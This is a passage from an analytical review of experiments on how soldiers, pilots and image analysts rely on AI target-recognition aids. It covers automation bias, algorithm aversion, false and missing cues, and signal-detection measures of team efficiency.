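The researchers found no clear sign of tunnelling. Soldiers reported the civilian in the window 87.5% of the time, and neither kind of mark notably changed this rate. But soldiers were no quicker to look at the approaching figure with marks than without, and they made about as many friend-or-enemy errors. The glow also made them more frustrated than having no mark, and several complained of eye discomfort, possibly because the glow seemed to flicker.

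The result is weak evidence against tunnelling. Yeh found the effect with unexpected targets, but here the civilian appeared on about 80% of trials, always in one of four windows, and kept moving. The approaching figure was also easy to find, since soldiers usually looked at it within a second even without a mark. Marking it therefore hardly changed where they looked, so the mark was unlikely to draw their attention away from anything else.

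One result suggested that the glow might cause tunnelling. With the glow, soldiers reported 90% of the civilians who appeared at a preset time but only 81% of those who appeared while they were looking at the approaching figure. The researchers consider this finding tentative.

The virtual-reality headset limited the test too. The civilians appeared 12 to 31 degrees from the centre of view, but real threats can appear more than 60 degrees away. The simulation also did not measure whether soldiers lost track of where they had been searching, a problem that occurred in the trial of the ATLAS vehicle aid.

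The Army intends to use target recognition in combat vehicles and headsets. *Virtual Reality Framework for Design and Evaluation of Multispectral Computer Vision Algorithms* (2024) names one such headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, and describes a virtual environment for designing and testing similar displays. The HoloLens and simulated checkpoint experiments can help designers choose what to test, but they are only indirect evidence of how well soldiers search with military headsets and vehicle sights in 2026.

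### False marks and missing marks

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, compared the two kinds of error an aid can make. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in still pictures of grassland. An icon above an object meant the aid had identified it as a tank. The aid missed some tanks for one group, while for the other it marked every tank but also some houses. Its reliability ranged from 25% to 100%.

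False icons reduced accuracy much more than missing ones. Participants who saw false icons were more than four times as likely to miss a tank, even though every tank was marked, and twice as likely to click on something else. They also searched for less time as the number of false icons rose, so the researchers suspected they had given up. False icons were most harmful when the tanks were far away and hard to see. Missing icons never made participants less accurate than they were with no aid.

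Despite this gap in performance, the two groups trusted the aid about equally, so a survey of trust would not have revealed which aid was causing more errors.

But the design may have exaggerated the difference. At 25% reliability, the group with missing icons had 36 tanks to find, nine of them marked. The group with false icons had only nine, along with 27 marked houses. People may stop searching too early when targets are rare, so the shortage of tanks could account for some of that group's misses.

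Participants also had no time limit and nothing else to do, which made it easier to compensate for missing icons. A vehicle gunner may have several jobs at once. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) simulated this by having 24 students find targets around their own vehicle, operate a ground robot and answer spoken questions. Each 15-minute drive included ten hostile targets and ten neutral ones. A vibrating belt and a dot on the screen signalled the direction of hostile targets only.

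Each student used one of two aids, both 60% reliable. The table averages the results over three versions of the robot task.

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile targets signalled** | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| **False alarms** | 8 | 0 |
| **Hostile targets found** | 66% | 55% |
| **Neutral targets found** | 36% | 49% |

The effect depended on how well students thought they could control their attention. Those who rated themselves highly found more hostile targets with the miss-prone aid, apparently because they ignored many of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms, including genuine ones. Those who rated themselves low did better with the false-alarm-prone aid, because with the miss-prone aid they seemed to wait for signals that often never came. Only 12 students used each aid, so each comparison depends on a few people.

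The detection of neutral targets measures how much attention gunners had left for things the aid didn't signal. In a 2007 experiment, Chen and Terrence found that a reliable aid helped gunners detect hostile targets but made them notice fewer neutral ones. They thought the aid made it easier to switch between the gun and the robot. Gunners who look at the gun's display only after a signal can miss unmarked targets because they are looking elsewhere the rest of the time, even if they never stare too long at a marked one.

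How reliable an aid must be to be worth having depends on the type of error it makes and how much else the operator has to do. Chen and Terrence cite an analysis by Wickens and Dixon that puts the minimum at about 70%. But Monfort's participants did no worse with a miss-prone aid that was only 25% reliable than they did alone, while even a small share of false icons made them miss more tanks.

### Detectors that find some people more easily

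A mark can also influence identification if the detector finds some kinds of people more easily than others. Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot* describes Canadian military research on this problem. Researchers told soldiers how reliable an automatic target detector was and how likely it was to detect a soldier compared with a civilian, then had them decide when to shoot.

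Suppose a detector marks 80% of soldiers and 40% of civilians, and there are equal numbers of both. Two-thirds of marked people will be soldiers, compared with a quarter of unmarked people. A mark meant only to show that a person is present therefore also suggests that the person is a soldier, and the absence of a mark suggests that a person is a civilian. But if civilians outnumber soldiers nine to one, only about 18% of marked people will be soldiers.

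Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, told Motherboard that participants who knew about the detector's bias were more likely to follow that bias when identifying people. They also detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias.

Following the bias can be sensible, because a mark in this example doubles the odds that the person is a soldier. But the operator must also consider how many civilians are nearby, just as a gunner must consider who might lack a transponder. The operator could also count the same evidence twice. For example, if the detector finds soldiers more easily because of their rifles, the operator could treat the mark and the rifle as separate evidence. Hollands's comments do not include identification error rates, so we cannot tell from them whether knowing about the bias made participants more accurate.

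### Showing how certain the software is

A display can also show how likely a marked person is to be hostile. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested this with 36 soldiers in a revised version of the checkpoint simulation and analyzed the data from 29 of them. Each soldier used a plain box, a box with a bar and a box with ten dots. The filled part of the bar or the number of filled dots showed the estimated probability that the figure was an enemy. The estimate changed up to ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

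The researchers predicted that these displays would reduce errors, but they found little evidence of this. For figures that started far away and wore a clear camouflage pattern, the dots may even have increased some errors. An estimated 33% of soldiers' "enemy" answers were wrong with the dots, compared with 18% with the plain box. The error rate for "friendly" answers was almost the same, at 37% with the dots and 38% with the box.

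Gardony and colleagues concluded that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could not see the figure well. If so, the extra trust may have led them to shoot more friendly figures. However, the margins of error overlap, and the increase could be due to chance.

Time pressure may explain why the displays did not help. The researchers had added a points system and a small chance that an enemy would shoot first. Soldiers answered in an average of 3.3 seconds, compared with 15.7 seconds in the earlier study, so they often decided while the estimate was still at its least accurate.

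The paper does not separate out the trials where the estimate pointed to the wrong side, so it cannot show whether soldiers caught more of the aid's errors. Gardony and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe in which displaying uncertainty reduced attentional tunnelling. That may help people find what the software had not marked, but would not necessarily help them reject a wrong mark.

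### Giving reasons for a highlight

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) directly measured how often people accepted a wrong highlight. In their online experiment, 126 participants each steered a ship and watched how six others moved in response. One of the six was either hunting the participant's ship or shadowing it at a distance. After five moves, software highlighted the ship it judged most suspicious in yellow. Half the participants also saw a reason, such as that the ship had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves.

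The highlight raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, but the software alone was right 87% of the time. Adding reasons for the highlight made no significant difference to accuracy. When the highlight was wrong, participants accepted it 68% of the time without a reason and 74% of the time with one. This difference could be due to chance, but reasons showed no sign of helping people catch more errors. Participants who saw reasons trusted the software more, rating their trust at an average of 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among those who didn't.

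The overall figures imply that participants rejected about four wrong highlights and nine correct ones in every 100 trials. They therefore needed a way to tell which highlights to doubt, rather than more suspicion of highlights in general.

The reasons were poorly suited to this because they described the same movements that had led the software to highlight the ship. If a harmless ship happened to move like a shadowing one, the software could give a true and convincing reason for the wrong answer. The participant could cause this coincidence by steering in the same direction as a ship on patrol. A warning about such coincidences, with advice to change course and see whether the ship followed, might have been more useful.

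Participants also stopped gathering evidence sooner when they had the highlight, after about 16 moves instead of 20. In the researchers' simulations, the software's accuracy kept improving until about the 24th move, when it reached 94%. By stopping early, participants made the software less accurate. An error caused this way is not an interaction failure as defined here, because more moves might have changed the software's output.

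When the researchers removed the aid for the last two trials, participants did worse than they had before using it. Two trials are too few for a precise estimate, but the result provides no evidence that working with the highlight taught people to recognise a hostile ship themselves.

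## AI advice on identifying aircraft: cadets, pilots and the public

In the highlighting experiments, participants saw the software's mark before making up their own minds. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to answer before they received advice, so any change of mind was visible. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as members of the public of similar age and education, but it is less clear that their training was the reason.

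### The task

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Then they classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In the five easier rounds they could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer, but in the five harder ones a feature was completely hidden.

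After most answers, a supposed team member offered an identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The instructions described this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. They also said the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or was still in testing and training. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

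The researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so about half of it was wrong, regardless of where it came from or how well tested the adviser was said to be. The experiment is a direct version of the fixed-output test because the same advice came with different descriptions.

### Who changed their answers

In the nine-country survey, participants changed their answers in 23% of rounds with advice. Describing an AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points, with other factors held constant. People were most likely to change their answers when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, but if the adviser was still in testing, they were more likely to change them for an AI than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect a partly trained human to make more mistakes than a partly trained machine.

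Participants with above-average trust in AI changed their answers substantially more often when the AI was described as well tested. The description made little difference to those with less trust, so a statement about testing may have the least effect on the people most likely to ignore a good aid.

Horowitz and Kahn also measured people's knowledge of AI and experience with it. The predicted rate of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with more, and 16% for those with the most. The researchers interpret this as algorithm aversion among novices, automation bias among people with a little knowledge, and more balanced reliance among the best informed.

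How often people changed their answers doesn't show who relied on the AI appropriately, because a change can correct an error or introduce one. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of such changes that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps people judge which advice to accept.

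### Counting accepted and rejected advice

For comparison with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues selected 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could have checked the answer against a visual guide. They counted switching to match wrong advice as automation bias, and not switching to match correct advice as algorithm aversion.

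| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier rounds with AI advice** | 516 | 1,592 |
| **Changed to match wrong advice** | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| **Did not change to match correct advice** | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The totals seem to include every easier round with AI advice, regardless of whether the advice was right or contradicted the participant. If 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and got AI advice in four rounds out of nine, that would make about 524 such rounds, close to the 516 in the table.

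The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% therefore understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. If half the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Kahn and colleagues' separate analysis of wrong-advice rounds gives almost the same rates, 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

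The figures for algorithm aversion are more misleading. They appear to include people who identified the aircraft correctly, got advice that agreed with them and kept their answer. By this count, someone who was right in every round and never changed an answer would show algorithm aversion about 50% of the time.

Practice scores allow a rough estimate of how many supposed rejections were actually cases of agreement. Cadets were right 77% of the time in practice. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate, they already agreed with the advice in about 199 of the 229 supposed rejections. That leaves about 30 rounds, or 6% of the total, in which a cadet kept a wrong answer despite correct advice. The public were right 52% of the time in practice, and the same calculation leaves about 300 rounds, or 19%.

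These estimates could be quite inaccurate, because practice was easier than the main task and the advice may not have been correct in half the rounds. Still, the similar rates of 44% and 45% don't show that the groups were equally averse to AI. They also don't establish that cadets rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice, since 30 rejections would not be far from the 20 cases in which they followed wrong advice. Another problem, which Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, is that a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

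On the same assumptions, the gap between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is larger than it first appears, because only people who start with the right answer can be talked out of it. Among those people, wrong AI advice would have led cadets to abandon the right answer about 10% of the time and the public about 35% of the time.

The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers after advice from either a human or an AI. The summary tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. The paper does not explain why the two sets differ, but the lower figures may count only some of the changes. In both sets, cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public.

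### What "tested" is worth

According to the figures in the text, the cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human made no significant difference to them. The matched public did not respond clearly to either the adviser's testing status or whether it was an AI or a human.

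Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets base their trust on evidence of reliability, which is reasonable given the information they had. In this experiment, though, the "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others, so relying on them more brought no benefit. Cadets probably accepted some wrong advice from "tested" advisers that they would have rejected from an adviser still in testing. Those errors would be interaction failures, because describing the adviser differently would have prevented them without changing the advice.

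Outside the laboratory, a statement about testing is usually more informative, but the test results may not hold in new conditions, as with Project Maven's algorithms in snow. The experiment avoided this problem by describing the testing as done "under these conditions", which developers can't always promise.

An earlier experiment by Randall Spain and James Bliss found a similar problem when an aid had an impressive label. They asked 41 people to pick out blurred or otherwise degraded targets from distractors, with help from an aid called either "expert" or "novice". Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* reports that participants were more likely to comply with the "expert" and to confirm targets that it had falsely identified.

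In a survey reported in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, US service members also said they trusted military AI more when it was described as highly precise, supervised by humans and used for non-lethal purposes such as collecting intelligence. The survey asked about hypothetical systems, so it doesn't show whether service members would check the output of a "precise" system less carefully.

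### Training or skill?

Defense One (2026) presented the cadet study as reassuring news that cadets can learn to be more appropriately sceptical of AI. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped but say they cannot prove it, because they did not compare cadets before and after training, or trained cadets with untrained ones.

The groups differed in many other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools had become much more familiar. The cadets attended an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Cadets were more likely to be men and to have studied science or engineering. They were volunteers from a compulsory course, and fewer than half of the 529 whom the course director contacted completed the survey.

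The difference in skill may matter most, because it could lead the two groups to respond differently to the AI even if they trusted it equally. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, even with clear pictures and unlimited time. Suppose both groups believed the AI was right 70% of the time and that its errors were independent of their own. When the AI disagreed with them, a cadet who was right 77% of the time should have kept her answer, while a member of the public who was right 52% of the time should have changed his.

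Some of what the researchers call automation bias may therefore be a sensible response to doing badly on the practice aircraft. The nine-country survey supports this explanation. People who got all of them right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

There is also evidence against this explanation. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a large difference between cadets and the public. But five yes-or-no answers are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the effect of skill. A better test would be to train members of the public to identify the aircraft as accurately as the cadets, then see whether they still followed wrong advice more often.

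The cadets also doubted AI's accuracy more than the public did. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the public leaned the other way. But cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's possible benefits. The researchers' overall measure of attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so these opinions may explain little of the difference.

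### Random advice in a drone simulation

Participants deferred to AI much more in a drone simulation at the University of California, Merced. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran it with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online, and reported the results in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of possible targets for about two thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

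The robot warned participants that it could make mistakes, but its advice was random. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time online. Their accuracy in these rounds fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their answer, so their accuracy across all rounds fell only about half as much.

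People changed their answers in about two thirds of the cases where a robot disagreed with them. UC Merced's summary, *Study* (2024), instead reports that about two thirds of people let a robot change their minds. The rates from the aircraft experiment look much lower partly because they count all rounds with advice, including those where the advice matched the person's answer.

Looking only at disagreements allows a fairer comparison of the two experiments. In the aircraft task, the advice was right at random, so it contradicted about half of all first answers, regardless of their accuracy. If people changed their answers only when contradicted, they changed about twice as large a share of those answers as of all answers. The table gives two figures for each group in the aircraft task because the paper's two sets of rates differ.

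| Group | Changed their answer when the advice disagreed |
|---|---|
| **Cadets** | 13% or 28% |
| **Public of similar age and education** | 23% or 46% |
| **Drone simulation, laboratory** | 58% |
| **Drone simulation, online** | 67% |

Differences in the evidence available to participants probably explain much of the remaining gap. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants had a guide and could reason from the shape of the wings and tail. In the drone simulation, they had to rely on their memory of a symbol that was no longer visible. They rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100. Those who gave way to the robot had been less confident (about 50) than those who kept their answers (about 66).

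Participants also had little chance of discovering that the robot was guessing, because they never found out which answers were right. Counting disagreements would hardly have helped, because the random robot disagreed with them in about six rounds out of 12, only about two more than an accurate robot would have. That estimate assumes a person who is right 72% of the time, a robot that is right 90% of the time, and independent errors. Someone who noticed the extra disagreements could easily have blamed their own memory, and participants in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

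How the robot was presented seems to have mattered less. In the laboratory, it made no difference whether a life-sized humanoid robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. Online, participants deferred to a talking humanoid in about 68% of disagreements and to a box-like machine that displayed its answer as text in 65%.

Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model military procedures for identifying targets, but they tried to make participants take it seriously by showing them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike. The experiment suggests that asking people to be careful is not enough when they have no way to check the advice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the same problem, and they also had only about a minute to decide.

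### Pilots choosing between a human and an AI

The cadets received advice from one source at a time, but pilots in combat may have to choose between a colleague's report and a computer's. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, studied this choice with 37 French student pilots and 37 operational military pilots in a simulated ground-attack mission. The pilots chose between information from a human and from an AI, each with a stated reliability of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

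When the AI and the human were equally reliable, both groups preferred the human, and the operational pilots did so more strongly. The study tested whether older and more experienced people favour automation more, and this result went against that idea. It also differs from the cadet study, where labelling the advice as AI or human made no clear difference. A preference for humans may appear only when people have to choose between the two.

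Choosing the human over an equally reliable AI does not reduce a pilot's expected accuracy, but choosing a less reliable human would. The pilots may have interpreted the same stated reliability differently for the human and the AI. Marchand and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people trusted a human expert more than an expert machine, apparently because they assumed the human had more expertise.

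However, experience may not always lead people to prefer a human to an automated aid. Marchand and colleagues also describe a study by Lyons and Stokes of 40 people from an air base, with an average age of 36, who chose the automated aid more often as the risk increased. A similar study by Pearson and colleagues, with 126 students, found no clear preference. The samples differed in age, occupation and military background, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of combat experience.

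### Serving personnel and realistic systems

The largest experiment with military personnel used a close copy of an AI targeting aid. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations from the AI reduced this aversion.

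Reluctance to approve a strike that may kill civilians is not in itself algorithm aversion. An officer might reject the same recommendation from a human analyst because the expected harm is too great. Reducing this reluctance is useful only if the recommendations are good. In the ship experiment by Patton and colleagues, giving reasons for a highlight increased people's trust but did not help them catch wrong highlights.

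Most of these studies told participants about the adviser's reliability or testing. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, instead varied how well an aid performed during a mission. In the US Army's drone simulator, 22 trained operators spent an hour looking for a high-value target in a busy civilian area. They also had to check alerts from a new aid that reported armoured personnel carriers. The alerts were false 10% of the time for half the operators and 30% of the time for the rest.

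Two standard trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups, but operators with the better aid rated it as more consistent and were more willing to believe it over themselves when uncertain. An hour may not have been long enough to form a reliable view of the aid. If it raised 20 alerts, operators would have seen two false ones with the better version and six with the worse.

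The study was also too small to rule out a substantial effect on trust. The researchers had planned for 34 operators, but the pandemic limited recruitment. Most participants had already been on duty for more than 12 hours. The most tired operators distinguished most sharply between the good and bad versions of the aid, and Wilson and colleagues interpret this as fatigue making people more sensitive to an aid's failures. But the 22 participants were divided by aid and by three levels of fatigue, so each group had fewer than four members on average.

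The researchers recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggested targets but reported results only for trust. The study therefore cannot show whether operators checked the less reliable aid's alerts more carefully, and such checking matters more for preventing a wrong identification than how operators rated the aid afterwards.

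## Radar image analysts: finding where an error arises

In a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image, a vehicle appears as a few bright spots, and a line of trees can also produce strong echoes. When an analyst working with target recognition software marks the wrong object, the fault may lie in the algorithm, in the analyst's reading of the image or in how the analyst used the algorithm's output. Researchers can tell these apart by testing the algorithm alone, the analyst alone and the two together.

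### The diagnostic procedure

1. Run the algorithm on images with known contents and count its hits and false alarms.
2. Have analysts search the same images without the algorithm's marks.
3. Have them search the images with the marks.
4. Compare the joint score with the two separate scores, and with the best score the two could reach together.
5. Change one thing, such as the display or the aid's reliability, and test again.

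The images have to match because some are much harder than others. Eckstein and Irvine (2001), in *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition*, argued that a test must isolate the effect of the software's help from everything else that affects how well people read images. For example, an analyst who sees an image twice may remember where the target was. Researchers can reduce this problem by showing a mirror image the second time, or by having half the analysts start with the marks and half without.

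### The best score a team can reach

Suppose that the analyst and the aid make independent errors, and that the aid reports how strong its evidence is as well as its answer. The highest sensitivity they can reach together is then

team d′ = √(analyst d′² + aid d′²).

An analyst with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2.0 could therefore reach 2.5 together. If they score 1.8 together, the analyst has improved with the aid, and the result would look like a success in a test that skipped step 1, even though the aid alone would have scored 2.0.

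*Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making* (Sorkin, 2002) measures a team's efficiency as the square of the ratio of its actual d′ to the best possible d′. Here the efficiency is (1.8/2.5)², or 0.52, so the team has used about half the information available to it.

The loss in this example comes from how the analyst combined the aid's answers with her own. An analyst who copied every answer from the aid would score 2.0, so this analyst must have done more harm than good by departing from it. Poor eyesight or a blurred image can't explain the loss, because her score of 1.5 without the aid already includes their effects. The figures don't show why she departed from the aid. She may have distrusted it, or she may have trusted her own impression despite looking at the image less carefully than she did alone.

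Chance also has to be ruled out. With 100 images that contain a target and 100 that don't, a gap of 0.2 between two d′ scores could easily be luck.

The benchmark is too high if the same things tend to mislead both the analyst and the aid. For example, a tree that the algorithm labels a launcher may also look like one to the analyst. Sorkin's report gives a version of the formula for correlated judgments. The table applies it to the same analyst and aid.

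| Correlation between their errors | Best possible d′ | Efficiency of a team that scores 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.81 |

At a correlation of 0.75, the analyst's judgment adds nothing to the aid's, so the best policy is to copy the aid. A negative correlation would raise the best possible score above 2.5. Someone who assumes independence can therefore badly misjudge how much a team is losing. The conclusion that the team did worse than the aid doesn't depend on the correlation, because it comes from comparing two measured scores.

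The best possible score is also lower if the aid answers only "target" or "no target", because a bare answer hides how close the decision was. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a study of how efficiently people use aids, gives an approximation for this case:

team d′ = √(analyst d′² + aid d′² − 0.3 × analyst d′ × aid d′).

The analyst and aid in the example could then reach a score of about 2.3 rather than 2.5, and a score of 1.8 would mean an efficiency of 0.61.

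### Expert analysts with more and less reliable marks

In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues tested 12 expert SAR analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, including targets and distractors, and a simulated ATR system marked some of the objects with red rectangles. In different blocks of 12 images, 80%, 50% or 33% of the marked objects were real targets, and the researchers told the analysts the figure for each block. The analysts also searched an unmarked, mirror-image version of each block.

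| Share of marks that were correct | Hits, without and with marks | False alarms, without and with marks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% → 71% | 18% → 27% |
| 50% | 69% → 69% | 24% → 23% |
| 33% | 66% → 52% | 26% → 21% |

The analysts reported more targets and more distractors when the marks were reliable, and fewer of both when they were unreliable. Setter and colleagues concluded that the marks had changed the analysts' response criterion rather than their sensitivity. Someone who looked only at the hits would have thought the 80% aid made analysts better at recognising targets.

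The evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weaker. The researchers found no significant effect of reliability on the change in d′, but with only 12 analysts they could have missed a modest one. With the 80% aid, average d′ rose from 1.58 to 1.79. With the 33% aid, the paper reports a rise from 1.08 to 1.33, but d′ calculated from the average hit and false-alarm rates falls from about 1.06 to 0.87. Averaging each analyst's d′ can give a different result from calculating d′ from average rates, but because the two results here differ in direction, it is hard to say whether the 33% aid helped.

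Reporting fewer targets with the 33% aid may have been reasonable rather than a sign of excessive distrust. If half the objects in an image were targets, a mark that was right only a third of the time would be evidence that the marked object was a distractor. A mark from the 50% aid would give no evidence either way, which fits the lack of any change in that block. The paper doesn't report what share of the objects were targets, so this explanation is a guess.

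The study doesn't report how many of the targets the simulated system marked, so readers can't calculate the system's own d′ or the team's efficiency. It also doesn't separate the results for marked and unmarked objects, so readers can't tell why false alarms increased with the 80% aid. If the extra false alarms were mostly marked distractors, the analysts were accepting the system's errors; if they were mostly unmarked, the analysts had become more willing to report targets in general.

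### When every mark is wrong

A US Air Force study shows how an average can hide both the benefit and the harm of an aid. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997), 12 volunteers looked for a Scud missile launcher in 180 SAR images, once with cueing marks and once without. None had operational experience with radar, though nine had taken part in similar experiments. Every image also contained a van and a truck that resembled the launcher.

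A real detection algorithm marked the four most suspicious spots in each image with boxes. Volunteers could turn the boxes off or choose an unmarked spot. They found the launcher 79% of the time and took about five and a half seconds, with or without the boxes. They were more confident in their answers with the boxes.

The average concealed large differences between images.

| Position of the four boxes | Launcher found, all sites | Launcher found among scattered pines | Average time for correct answers |
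|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 79% | 63% | 5.5 seconds |
| None on a vehicle | 71% | 51% | 8.3 seconds |
| On the launcher and the truck | 80% | 53% | 5.0 seconds |
| On all three vehicles | 88% | 82% | 4.2 seconds |

See and colleagues concluded that people do worse with entirely wrong marks than with no marks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 79% figure without boxes covers all 180 images, while the 71% figure with wrong boxes covers only the 60 in which the algorithm missed every vehicle. In the open-ground images among those 60, volunteers found the launcher 100% of the time, compared with 95% for all open-ground images without boxes. Wrong boxes are unlikely to have helped, so these images were probably easier than average. Among the trees, the images the algorithm failed on may have been harder than average for people too.

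The researchers could have settled this, because every volunteer also saw those 60 images without boxes. If accuracy was already 71% without boxes, the images were hard and the boxes did no harm, whereas 79% would mean the boxes caused the loss.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy at the site with scattered pines. Volunteers were more confident when boxes marked the launcher and the truck than when there were no boxes (4.3 versus 3.1 out of 6), but they were right 53% of the time with boxes and 63% without. See and colleagues regarded the added confidence as a benefit of the aid, since operators have to keep making decisions in difficult conditions. But if accuracy does not also rise, the added confidence can stop an operator from asking for a second look.

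### The best alarm threshold for a team

Designers can diagnose the algorithm accurately and still make the wrong change, because the best alarm threshold for an aid alone is not necessarily the best for the aid and operator together. Sorkin and Woods (1985) showed this in *Systems with Human Monitors*.

An invented example shows why. An aid with a d′ of 2.0 screens 1,000 objects, 50 of them targets, and an analyst has ten minutes to check its alerts. If she has about three seconds for each, she confirms 70% of the genuine alerts and 30% of the false ones. If she has seven or eight seconds, she confirms 95% of the genuine alerts and 5% of the false ones.

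| | Middling threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Targets marked by the aid** | 42 | 32 |
| **False alarms by the aid** | 152 | 48 |
| **Time to check each alert** | 3 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| **Targets confirmed by the analyst** | 29 | 30 |
| **False alarms confirmed by the analyst** | 46 | 2 |

If missing a target is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the middle threshold is better for the aid alone, because it misses 10 fewer targets. The strict threshold is better for the team, because the analyst has time to look at each alert and so confirms one more target and almost no false ones.

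The result reverses when the analyst has more time. If she could spend seven or eight seconds on each of the 194 alerts from the middling threshold, she would confirm about 40 targets and 8 false alarms. She can remove false alarms, but if she looks only at alerts, she can't recover a target the aid left unmarked. The right threshold therefore depends on how many analysts are on duty and how busy they are, and it can change during a mission even if the algorithm and the terrain stay the same.

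See and colleagues describe an experiment by Fulkerson (1980) that isolated the effect of false alarms. Participants searched SAR images for targets such as missile sites and convoys, using an aid that always marked the real target along with one, four or eight false ones. They did significantly better with the aid than without it only when it marked one false target, although the results with one and four false targets did not differ significantly.

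### How real teams compare with the benchmark

Bartlett and McCarley used simpler images to measure how far people fall short of the best possible score. In three experiments, students judged whether a square of coloured dots was mostly orange or mostly blue. They did this alone and with an aid that had a d′ of 3.0, and learned after every trial whether they were right.

The students' average hit and false-alarm rates imply a d′ of about 2.0 alone and 2.6 with the aid. The best possible d′ was about 3.6, so their efficiency was roughly 0.52, which happens to match the worked example. They did better than if they had tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid. But their d′ was 0.29 lower, on average, than if they had followed whichever was more accurate, the aid or themselves.

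Ignorance of the aid's accuracy probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers told the students that it was right 93% of the time. In two of the experiments, the aid also showed a number indicating the strength of its evidence. The students could have followed the aid when the number was high and relied on their own judgement when it was low, but they did no better than those who saw only the colour. Rewarding correct answers with points made no clear difference either.

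This makes a proposal by Setter and colleagues look less promising. They suggested that a system show its confidence in each mark, so that analysts would accept strong marks readily and examine weak ones more closely. This would raise hits without raising false alarms as much, but only if analysts used the confidence ratings. Expert analysts may be more willing to use them than students judging coloured dots, since Setter's analysts did respond to the reliability of each block.

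The shortfall seems to grow as aids improve. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people worked with and without aids of different reliability. They fell furthest below the best possible score when the aid was most reliable and when their own task was hardest. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020) found a similar pattern, in which people got near-optimal results with an aid whose accuracy was close to chance. People seem to adjust their reliance too little when an aid's quality changes, so the same moderate reliance is about right for a poor aid but far too low for a good one.

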